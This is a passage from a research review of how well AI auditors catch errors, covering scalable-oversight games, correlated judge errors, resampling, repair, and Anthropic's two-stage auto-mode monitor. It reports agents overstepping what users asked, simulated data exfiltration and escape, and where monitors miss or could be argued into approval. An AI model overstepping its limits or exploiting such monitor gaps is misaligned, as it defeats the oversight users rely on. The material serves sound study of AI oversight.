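In the last two rows, the auditor has to find the flaw in an argument that a program is correct or faulty. When the argument reached the right verdict for a bad reason, the best model found the flaw only 40.1% of the time. In these cases, the auditor has no wrong verdict to show that the argument contains a mistake. The human experts did even worse on these arguments, so some of the flaws may have no single clear description.

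In the two rows about science and theorems, o3 could see a correct solution next to the flawed one, and it agreed with the experts about the first error more often than the best unaided model did. The differences are small enough that chance could explain at least some of them. Still, auditing seems hard partly because the auditor doesn't know what the right solution looks like. A reference solution or a good set of tests could help a weaker auditor by supplying that information.

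The models in the study date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### How does success change with the ability gap?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of an ability gap. They had models play four games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight. In one game, a model hides a malfunction in a program and an auditor tries to spot it. In another, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a third decides who is right.

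They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the author's rating is A and the auditor's is B, the auditor's chance of winning is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − B)/400))

If the auditor and the author have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning. If the author is rated 400 points higher in the game itself, the auditor's chance is about 9%.

The researchers measured a model's general ability separately from its rating in a game, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They expected the game rating to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, rise with general ability, then level off once the model had mastered the game. The outcome of an audit depends on how quickly each side's rating rises with general ability.

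In the debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the hidden-malfunction game, general ability helped the author more than the auditor, but only because stronger authors more often produced a malfunction that worked. Working malfunctions from stronger authors were no harder to detect than those from weaker authors. This differs from Zhou and colleagues' result for ordinary mistakes, although the programs in the game were simple and the malfunctions were often obvious to people.

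The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the author were 400 points ahead in general ability, allowing for a chain of increasingly able models in which each checks the next. The estimates ranged from 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company to 51.7% in debate, where a judge would be right half the time by guessing. Success generally became less likely as the gap grew.

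These estimates extrapolate from lines fitted to results from artificial games, so they are a poor guide to any real auditor's exact catch rate. The audited models in those games were also trying to win, and catch rates measured on honest errors do not apply to a model that is trying to pass the audit.

### Work with no easy check

Research proposals are difficult to audit because nobody has done the research yet. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell sound proposals from unsound ones. Its original labels came from reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Those reviewers may have seen results that the proposals don't contain, so experts also judged 327 proposals from the text alone.

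Against the experts' labels, the average catch rate was 35.2% and the average false-alarm rate was 8.8%. These rates correspond to a signal-detection criterion of about 0.9, which means the models were very reluctant to flag problems. Using the conference labels instead hardly changed the catch rate.

A more aggressive prompt raised the catch rate to 85.0%, but macro F1, which weights performance on sound and unsound proposals equally, rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%. Macro F1 would have risen far more if false alarms had stayed rare, so the prompt must also have led the models to reject many more sound proposals.

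*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

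The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as that researcher in 60% of pairs. Choosing at random would give 50%, and other researchers would agree with that researcher in an estimated 77%. The lowest score was about 41%, and every model except Fable 5 scored close enough to 50% that the result may be due to chance. Because there were so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

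The models performed poorly because the task had no counterexample to find and no answer to compare with. An ability gap does not explain these results, since several of the models tested, including Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, were newer than the one that wrote the proposals.

Baig and colleagues found two biases that made the models' judgements worse. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs that answered the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

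The human figure of 77% also has limitations. It applies to pairs chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. To calculate the 77%, Baig and colleagues often had to combine scores from two people who had each read only one of the proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

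A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had put in enough effort to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. But it was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

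## Does an auditor from another model family help, and do several auditors help more?

A model that gets an answer wrong because it misunderstands something will probably misunderstand the same thing when it audits the answer, but a model from another company, with different training, might not. That is why CrossAudit won't run if its settings name the same company for author and auditor, and it is also the main argument for using several auditors. How much either approach helps depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

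Lu and colleagues used nine benchmarks to compare how each of their 37 models audited its own answers, answers from other models in its family (such as the different sizes of Llama 3), and answers from other families.

### Measuring the benefit

Their main measure is *verifier gain*, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the author's own. The auditor accepts a share 1 − f of the correct answers and a share 1 − c of the faulty ones, so:

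verifier gain = (1 − e)(1 − f) / ((1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − c)) − (1 − e)

Suppose 200 of an author's 1,000 answers are wrong, and the auditor has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It accepts 720 correct answers and 40 wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 94.7% are correct, compared with 80% of all the answers, a gain of 14.7 percentage points.

The gain can't exceed the author's error rate, since accuracy can't go above 100%. False alarms reduce it fairly little. If this auditor flagged 30% of the correct answers instead of 10%, it would discard another 160 of them, but the gain would only fall to 13.3 points.

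The researchers tested whether the verifier gain predicts real improvement by pairing 12 of the models in all 144 combinations of author and auditor. The author had up to ten attempts to give an answer that the auditor accepted. The actual improvement in accuracy correlated with the verifier gain, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three. Calculating the gain requires only one round of auditing, so comparing pairs of models this way takes little compute.

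### Same model, same family, different family

Gains were smallest when a model audited itself and largest when it audited models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems gained no more from auditing themselves, but they were more useful as auditors of other families. Auditing helped more on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on tests of factual knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

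Larger auditors raised fewer false alarms, but they did not reliably miss fewer errors. The miss rate often rose with size, as when DeepSeek models audited other DeepSeek models. A company that switches to a larger auditor from the same family as the model being audited may therefore get fewer false alarms but let more errors through.

Part of the gap between self-auditing and auditing other families comes from differences in how strong the audited models are. A strong model that audits itself has few errors to remove, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that those few are hard to spot. When the same model audits other families, many of the audited models are weak, so the average gain would be larger even if the auditor had no bias towards its own work.

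Lu and colleagues also measured how alike two models' solutions were, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The auditor accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more alike. Across families, the gain fell significantly as similarity rose, while within families the gains were too small to show a clear pattern. This is suggestive, but it has the same problem, because two accurate models will give similar solutions when both are usually right.

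### Do reasoning models already check themselves?

Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the two families trained to reason at length, gained almost nothing from auditing themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving a problem, so a separate audit finds little more. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which did gain something from self-auditing.

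The pattern fits the explanation, but it comes from four model families that differ in many other ways, and a model can write "wait" without checking anything. Another result in the paper suggests that the explanation is incomplete. In both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, models trained to reason missed more of their own errors and gained less from auditing themselves than the same models did before that training. Spontaneous checking can't explain this in Qwen2.5, because the trained version hardly ever does it. A more direct test would stop one model from checking its work as it solves problems, then see whether self-auditing starts to help.

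### Shared blind spots

The best evidence that models favour their own errors comes from a study of medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about the images, then audit the answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers, a catch rate of 29.0%.

A high miss rate on their own errors could mean that the models accept many wrong answers, whichever model wrote them. The researchers therefore had every model audit wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. Their statistical analysis accounted for differences in how readily each auditor accepted wrong answers and how convincing each model's errors were, which deals with the problem in Lu and colleagues' comparison. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds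 of acceptance between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher, depending on the model. An auditor that would accept half of another model's wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable ones of its own.

The bias remained when the auditor solved the problem again without seeing the first answer. In a test on answers known to be wrong, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time. The model misread the picture in the same way twice, rather than just deferring to a plausible answer it had been shown.

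Asking a narrower question did help. The researchers took an accepted answer and a rival answer, worked out what visible detail would distinguish them, and had the same model look for that detail without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones. So even the model that wrote the answer can add some information if the audit makes it do something different. The medical questions were harder to audit than most, though. On general images, five of the models accepted 22 to 34 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers.

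A similar problem occurs in mathematics. In *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning*, Alwani and Wang had a model write both a solution and the coded checks for it. The checks often contained the same error as the solution, so they passed. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the false-acceptance rate was 13.8%. It rose from 1.4% on the easiest of five levels to 30.8% on the hardest, perhaps partly because the model gets more of the harder problems wrong.

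They then had large models from other families write the checks. These models saw the problem but not the solution, and an answer passed only if their checks agreed. Of 498 answers, 171 passed and all 171 were correct, but the system did not approve the other 327. If the author model was right on, say, three quarters of the problems, more than half of its correct answers did not pass. Other things changed along with the model family, so it is hard to know how much the change of family contributed.

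*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so here too the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than Opus reviewing its own work. All 30 items contained errors, so the study can't provide a false-alarm rate for any of these combinations.

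### Combining independent auditors

Using several auditors requires a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose k auditors each have catch rate c and false-alarm rate f, and their mistakes are independent.

If any single flag is enough to flag the work, a fault escapes only when all k auditors miss it, which happens with probability (1 − c)^k. The same reasoning applies to correct work, so:

catch rate = 1 − (1 − c)^k

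false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If all the auditors must agree before the work counts as flagged, the rates are:

catch rate = c^k

false-alarm rate = f^k

With several auditors, accepting a flag from any one of them raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, while requiring all of them to agree lowers both. A majority vote gives rates in between. For three independent auditors that each have a rate of p, the majority's rate is 3p² − 2p³.

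The table assumes three auditors, each with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, checking work in which 5% of items are faulty. The last three columns show the results when their verdicts are correlated. These columns assume that the auditors always give the same verdict on 40% of the items and judge the rest independently. For example, the catch rate when any flag counts becomes 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 99.2%, or about 92%.

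| Rule | Catch rate, independent | False-alarm rate, independent | Flag precision, independent | Catch rate, correlated | False-alarm rate, correlated | Flag precision, correlated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One auditor | 80% | 10% | 30% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Any flag counts | 99% | 27% | 16% | 92% | 20% | 19% |
| Two of three agree | 90% | 2.8% | 63% | 86% | 5.7% | 44% |
| All three agree | 51% | 0.1% | 96% | 63% | 4.1% | 45% |

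Correlation reduces the accuracy of unanimous verdicts the most. Three independent auditors would almost never all flag the same correct answer, so a unanimous flag would be right 96% of the time. With the correlation, it is right only 45% of the time, about the same as a majority vote.

### How independent are real models?

A correlation of 0.4 between two models' errors is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391 across all pairs, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means both models are wrong on exactly the same questions.

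A formula from survey sampling turns this into a number of effective votes. If k judges have an average correlation of φ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For the nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, compared with 1.96 for five judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula levels off at 1/φ, about 2.6 here.

If the nine models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was actually right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent.

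Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603. A panel of only the best model from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel of nine models had.

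Ambiguous questions can't fully explain why the models' errors were correlated. Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, and took the most popular of 100 people's answers as correct. If all nine models preferred a defensible second choice, that would count as nine correlated errors. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. It had 1.99 on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, where the labels did not depend on a poll. The exact number of effective votes may be different in a real audit, because the models are not the newest and none of these tasks is quite an audit.

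Some evidence suggests that models from different families overlap less in the errors they find. In Song's study, two reviews by the same model shared 52% of the errors that either one found, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. *VStress* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference, with auditors' errors overlapping by 78% for repeated use of one model, 54% for models in the same family and 32% across families. However, the same table gives cross-family pairs the highest correlation, 0.69 compared with 0.21 for repeated use of one model. This is hard to reconcile with the overlap figures unless the correlation is with the right answer.

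It makes sense to measure the overlap on a sample of the actual work, since company names are a poor guide to it.

### Repeated and pooled readings

Running one auditor several times is the simplest way to get more verdicts. Going from one reading to eight raised the catch rate of Dong's auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, on short programs from 10.7% to 30.0%. Eight independent readings would have caught about 60%. The false-alarm rate rose from about 4.5% to 16.0%, also roughly half of what independent readings would have given.

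The bell-curve formulas give a d′ of about 0.45 for one reading and 0.47 for eight, so the extra readings had almost the same effect as making the auditor stricter. Across all 1,020 programs, the seven extra readings would catch about 21 more faults and raise about 105 more false flags, or five false flags for every extra catch.

The catch rate was still rising at the eighth reading, which added 1.9 points on average. That figure is the number of faulty programs that exactly one reading flagged (17), divided by the number of readings times the number of faulty programs (8 × 110). Anyone who has run an auditor several times on known faults can use the same calculation to decide whether the last reading was worth having.

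Dong also pooled 20 readings: eight by Terra, eight by Claude Haiku 4.5 and four by GPT-6 Astra. Together they caught 48.2% of the faulty programs and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones, for a d′ of about 0.3. That is lower than Terra's alone and well below Astra's 0.8. With 11% of the programs faulty, about 14% of the pool's flags would point to a faulty program.

Pooling was therefore a poor way to catch more faults in this case. Terra alone, with the extra sentence telling it to look for what the visible tests missed, caught 60.9% at nearly the same false-alarm rate. But this was a weak test of diversity, because two of the three models came from the same company, and Haiku, which was also the author, ran at temperature zero and gave nearly the same verdict each time. Dong estimates that the 20 readings were worth about 13.

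More readings also can't find everything. After 40 readings by six models, 32 of the 110 faulty programs still had no flag.

### Majority votes and weights

A majority vote returns the auditors' usual verdict more often than a single auditor does, so it improves accuracy when each auditor is right more than half the time and reduces it when each is usually wrong.

Hu and colleagues tested majority voting with five simulated auditors. When each auditor gave the wrong verdict 35% of the time, voting raised balanced accuracy from 65.8% to 77.4%, but when each was wrong 65% of the time, voting lowered it from 35.9% to 23.6%. Voting made no difference when all five auditors made the same mistakes.

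This applies separately to faulty and correct work. An auditor can be right most of the time and still miss most faults, in which case majority voting makes it miss even more. If five independent readings each caught 10.7% of the faults, the rate for a single reading by Terra, a majority vote would catch only about 1%.

Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, tested whether one vote from a different source could make a panel more accurate. Seven models judged 3,241 short programs without running them, and their majority verdict was right 82.44% of the time. Shu then replaced one of the majority's votes with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. This raised accuracy to 85.62%, although one vote can only change 4–3 decisions, which made up 16.2% of the total.

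The tests alone did better still, at 87.60%, so it would have been best to leave the panel out. The comparison somewhat favours the tests, because they were part of the full set used to decide whether a program was correct. Every correct program would pass them, so they could not raise a false alarm. At least five of the seven models agreed in 370 of the panel's 569 errors, so sending only the close votes to a person or a better check would leave those errors uncorrected.

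Giving more weight to better auditors is an obvious improvement on a simple vote. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, which does this with very few labels. An author model writes many answers to a question, dozens of small auditors score them, and Weaver picks the answer with the best weighted score.

The difficulty is finding out how good each auditor is without knowing which answers are right. Weaver works it out from how often the auditors agree. If two auditors' mistakes are independent, the share of answers that both of them flag is:

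share both flag = e × c₁ × c₂ + (1 − e) × f₁ × f₂

Each auditor's own flag rate gives another equation. Weaver estimates the error rate e from a small labelled sample, about 1% of the data. Three auditors then give six equations, three from the pairs and three from the individual flag rates, which is enough to solve for their three catch rates and three false-alarm rates. With more auditors, Weaver chooses the rates that best fit all the equations. It also discards auditors that seem too poor to be useful.

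Weaver chose the right answer 17.1% more often than averaging the auditors' scores equally did, and 13.5% more often than taking the author's most common answer, which needs no auditor. This implies that equal averaging did worse than using no auditors.

Kohli had much less success with weights. Two standard methods, one of which used the right answers to set the weights, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Weights probably helped Weaver more because its auditors varied more in quality. Kohli's nine models had error rates from 28% to 36%, so there was little reason to prefer one over another. The success rates of Weaver's auditors differed by up to 37.5 points, and the system could gain a lot by giving the better ones more weight. But Weaver's equations assume that auditors make mistakes independently. If several auditors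 share a blind spot, they will agree when they are wrong, and the method will treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

### Auditors that repeat earlier alarms

Auditors can also lose their independence by reading each other's conclusions. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain in which six AI agents each handled one step, such as manufacture or freight, and filed a report. In some runs, one step contained a fault. A separate auditor read the reports and had to say where the fault had entered, if there was one.

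The auditor largely passed on what the agents had reported and hardly ever raised an alarm by itself. In 7,996 fault-free runs where no agent had reported a problem, it raised no alarms. In fault-free runs where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor wrongly blamed a step 34.4% of the time when one model ran the chain and 62.6% when the other did.

Real faults produced the same behaviour. In 59.5% of the faulty runs that Arslan analysed with GPT-4.1 mini running the chain, no agent named the true source of the fault. The auditor found the source in 4.1% of those runs, worse than picking one of the five possible steps at random. It found the source in 60.3% when it read the original documents instead of the reports, so the task was not too hard.

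Arslan then deleted the line giving the agent's suspected source from the reports and left the agent's observations in place. On the runs where no agent had named the true source, the auditor's success rate rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. Where an agent had named it, the rate fell from 70.5% to 55.7%. Removing the line therefore raises the overall success rate if the agents fail to name the source in more than about a quarter of cases. In a second simulation, based on software development, removing the line had no clear downside.

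Hiding one auditor's verdict from another keeps the second opinion more independent, but it also withholds some useful information when the first auditor is usually right.

### Auditing in two stages

Most of the combinations above have every auditor read everything. It is cheaper to have a fast auditor read everything and a more careful one read only what the first flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives error rates for such a system.

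Claude Code is a programming agent that normally asks permission before it runs commands or changes files. In auto mode, an auditor running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides instead, although some low-risk actions, such as reading a file, skip the audit. The auditor has two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, the second stage reasons about the same information before making its own decision. The system stops the action only if both stages decide to block it.

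This rule requires all auditors to agree, so it should lower both the false-alarm rate and the catch rate. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate, real actions | Miss rate, artificial attempts |
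| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the catches on real actions, which raised d′ from 2.9 to 3.6 by the bell-curve formulas. If Anthropic had instead made the fast filter lenient enough to reach a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would have caught only about 59% of the real overreaching actions, compared with 83% for the two stages together. These calculations are rough because there were only 52 such actions, but the second stage seems to have made the system better at telling real overreaching from harmless actions, as well as more lenient. Both stages use the same model, so the improvement must come from the reasoning. Dong's repeated readings, which all did the same thing, brought no such improvement.

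The strict stage has to come first because the second stage checks only what the first one flags, so the overall miss rate can't fall below the filter's 6.6%. The filter can afford to be strict because most of its false alarms lead only to a second check. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of the filter's flags would be right, and interrupting the user for every flag would be unbearable. About 17% of the flags that remained after the second stage would be right.

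Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the auditor, so that the agent can't talk it into approving something, and hides the results of the agent's commands. The auditor sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Including the explanations and results made it worse at judging the overreaching actions. When it saw only the actions, without the user's messages, it had the fewest misses, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

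In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the auditor had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission for Claude to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the auditor's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Adding another stage of the same kind wouldn't help either, because under this rule a later stage can only remove flags.

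## When does an auditor make the finished work more accurate?

How an auditor's catch rate and false-alarm rate affect the finished work depends on what the system does with the auditor's verdicts. It can withhold flagged work, have the author start again, send the work back for repair, or use the verdicts to train the author. The same auditor can improve accuracy in one of these roles and reduce it in another. Suppose 2% of the author's answers are wrong, and the auditor flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. Withholding the flagged answers raises accuracy from 98% to 99.1%, but having the author repair them could lower it to 96.9%.

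### Withholding flagged work

If a system withholds flagged work, what matters is the accuracy of the rest, which is the first part of the verifier gain formula:

accuracy of accepted work = (1 − e)(1 − f) / ((1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − c))

Accepted work is more accurate than the author's work as a whole whenever the auditor flags a larger share of the faulty work than of the correct work, whatever the error rate. Before the audit, the odds that a piece of work is correct are (1 − e):e. Acceptance multiplies those odds by (1 − f)/(1 − c), which is above 1 exactly when c is greater than f.

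Some auditors would make the finished work less accurate because they flag correct work more often than faulty work. In Jin and Chen's study, Llama-3.1-8B did this when it had to explain and fix the programs it was checking. Withholding the programs it flagged would have lowered accuracy from 50% to 43%.

An auditor that makes the finished work more accurate can still discard many correct answers. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers when the auditor has a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

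| Error rate | Accuracy of accepted answers | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld | Correct answers lost per wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 90.0% | 120 | 80 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 97.7% | 30 | 95 | 3.2 |
| 2% | 99.1% | 12 | 98 | 8.2 |
| 1% | 99.6% | 6 | 99 | 16.5 |

Accuracy improves in every row, but by less and less. At a 1% error rate, the system withholds 99 correct answers to remove 6 wrong ones. Withholding answers is worthwhile only if one wrong answer does more harm than losing the number of correct answers in the last column.

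Sometimes an auditor barely improves accuracy. Withholding every short program that Dong's auditor flagged would raise accuracy from 89.2% to 90.8%, but it would discard 17.5% of the programs, and most of the discarded programs were correct. The accuracy of accepted work is therefore misleading unless it is reported with the share of work that the auditor accepted.

### Trying again until the auditor accepts

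If the author makes a new attempt each time the auditor flags an answer, a problem whose correct answer was rejected can still be answered correctly on a later attempt. With the auditor in the table and an error rate of 20%, every problem gets an accepted answer after an average of 1.25 attempts, and 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, compared with 800 without an auditor.

More attempts cannot push that figure above 90%, because each new attempt is as likely to be wrong as the last one, and the auditor is just as likely to miss the error. The first accepted answer is therefore equally likely to be correct whether it comes on the second attempt or the two-hundredth. For a problem that the author gets wrong a share e of the time, the ceiling is the accuracy of accepted work in the formula above. It reaches 100% only if the auditor never accepts a wrong answer.

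With resampling, false alarms do little harm, so a strict auditor is usually better. Suppose stricter instructions raise the catch rate from 60% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 50%. The ceiling on accuracy then rises from 90% to 95.2%, and the average number of attempts rises from 1.25 to 2.4.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that as an auditor gets stricter, accuracy approaches a limit set by how much likelier a correct answer is than a wrong one to pass the strictest audit. That audit accepts only the answers the auditor finds least suspicious. If a correct answer is 20 times likelier to pass it, and the model being audited is right 10% of the time, the odds of a correct answer rise from 1:9 to 20:9, an accuracy of 69%. The paper also proves that this limit cannot be predicted from the auditor's results at lenient settings. On one school mathematics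 problem, two auditors gave similar accuracy when the average number of attempts was small, but their accuracy diverged as they became stricter. An auditor that will reject many attempts before accepting one therefore needs to be tested at the strictness it will have in use.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that an imperfect check limits how much repeated attempts can improve accuracy. The check was a set of tests rather than an auditing model. Models of varying ability wrote programs for two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, until one passed the original tests, and a much larger set of tests then determined whether that program was correct. Weaker models were more likely to produce faulty programs that passed the original tests. Even with unlimited attempts, many of these models could not have matched the accuracy of a single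 attempt by GPT-4o. The faulty programs that passed were also more likely than correct ones to ignore instructions about naming and layout.

The researchers then scored different limits on the number of attempts. A correct program earned one point, a faulty program that passed the tests lost a set penalty of between zero and eight points, and a problem with no passing program scored nothing. The best limit was often below ten attempts, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. When the penalty for a faulty program was four points, the best limit was five or fewer for all four of the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to attempt the problem at all. With small penalties, the best limit for some models, such as Code Llama, was much higher, and with no penalty, another attempt can only help.

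### Why average rates mislead

Later attempts are worse than earlier ones because the author solves most of the easy problems straight away, which leaves mostly hard problems for later.

Stroebl and colleagues give figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. About 58% of the problems are easy, and the model solves them 87% of the time. It solves the other 42% only 13% of the time. The tests catch 75% of faulty programs and never reject a correct one. This table uses those figures to show what happens to 1,000 problems.

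| Attempt | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 559 | 110 | 84% |
| Second | 85 | 61 | 58% |
| Third | 28 | 39 | 42% |
| All later ones | 44 | 73 | 38% |

After one rejection, 83% of the problems still unsolved are hard ones. By the third attempt, the tests accept more faulty programs than correct ones. If a faulty program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the author should stop after two attempts.

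The average rates don't show this. The model is right 56% of the time across all the problems, and combining that with the tests' catch rate in the formula gives a ceiling of 84%. But that is the accuracy of programs accepted on the first attempt. With unlimited attempts, accuracy is only about 72%, because every hard problem eventually gets an accepted program and most of those are wrong.

Lu and colleagues treat the pooled figure as the accuracy that unlimited resampling would approach, which is right only if the problems are about equally difficult. Verifier gain is still useful for ranking pairs of models, as their tests with up to ten attempts showed, but it will overstate the improvement when the auditor mostly rejects answers to hard problems. The models that wrote and checked the answers in their study were open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Dorner and colleagues also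 used open models, so neither study shows the limit for today's strongest models.

False alarms also become more common as problems get harder. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that in experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the false alarm rate was 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. Resampling improves the answers to those hardest problems only if the auditor catches more than 49% of the wrong answers. An auditor whose catch rate is higher than its false alarm rate on average can still have a catch rate that is too low on the hardest problems, which use up most of the attempts.

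A measured ceiling on accuracy can be too high if solutions are graded too leniently. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when people read solutions with correct final answers, they found invalid reasoning in many of them. Drawing more samples did not make this less common. For someone who needs valid reasoning as well as the right answer, the ceiling is therefore lower than automatic scores suggest.

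### Sending flagged work back for repair

Repair gives the author the flagged work back, usually with the auditor's complaint, and asks for a new version. The new version may fix a fault or break something that was right. Let r be the chance that a repair fixes faulty work, and b the chance that it breaks correct work. The auditor sends back a share ec that is faulty and a share (1 − e)f that is correct, so:

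change in accuracy = ecr − (1 − e)fb

Suppose the same auditor as before, with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, checks 1,000 answers at a 5% error rate, so 50 are wrong. When an answer is flagged, the author fixes it 70% of the time if it was wrong and breaks it 20% of the time if it was correct. The auditor catches 30 wrong answers and the author fixes 21 of them. The auditor also flags 95 correct answers and the author breaks 19 of them, so the audit produces a net gain of two correct answers.

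| Error rate | Answers fixed | Answers broken | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 84 | 16 | +6.8 points |
| 10% | 42 | 18 | +2.4 points |
| 5% | 21 | 19 | +0.2 points |
| 2% | 8.4 | 19.6 | −1.1 points |
| 1% | 4.2 | 19.8 | −1.6 points |

The auditor and the quality of the repairs are the same in every row, and only the author improves. Once the author's error rate falls below one in 22, or about 4.5%, the auditor goes from improving accuracy to reducing it. A company that tested this arrangement on last year's model and then upgraded the author could therefore be losing accuracy without having changed the auditor.

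Repair therefore makes the work more accurate only when flag precision is higher than b/(r + b), which is 22% in this example. A catch rate above the false-alarm rate is not enough. At a 5% error rate, 24% of the flags are right, just above the minimum, but at a 2% error rate only 11% are right. Testing this condition requires only a sample of flagged work and the repaired versions.

The other rates probably change as the author improves, too. Auditors tend to catch a smaller share of a stronger author's errors, and the errors a stronger author still makes may be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds of reviewing its own work, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected 20%. Calculation mistakes, which are the easiest to fix on a second look, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. Both models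 are old, and neither had an outside auditor to point out its mistakes. A better author may also be less likely to change a correct answer when challenged, which would lower b and make an audit more likely to help.

### How often does repair spoil correct work?

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete measurement. Nemotron 3 Super wrote 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Of these 1,920 solutions, 384 had the wrong answer. Four open models read each solution separately, then debated its defects under a moderator. Nemotron got back every solution judged to have at least a minor defect, along with the complaints, and solved the problem again from scratch.

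| | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the audit | 384 | 1,536 |
| Flagged | 372 (96.9%) | 505 (32.9%) |
| Changed by the retry | 181 fixed (48.7%) | 18 broken (3.6%) |

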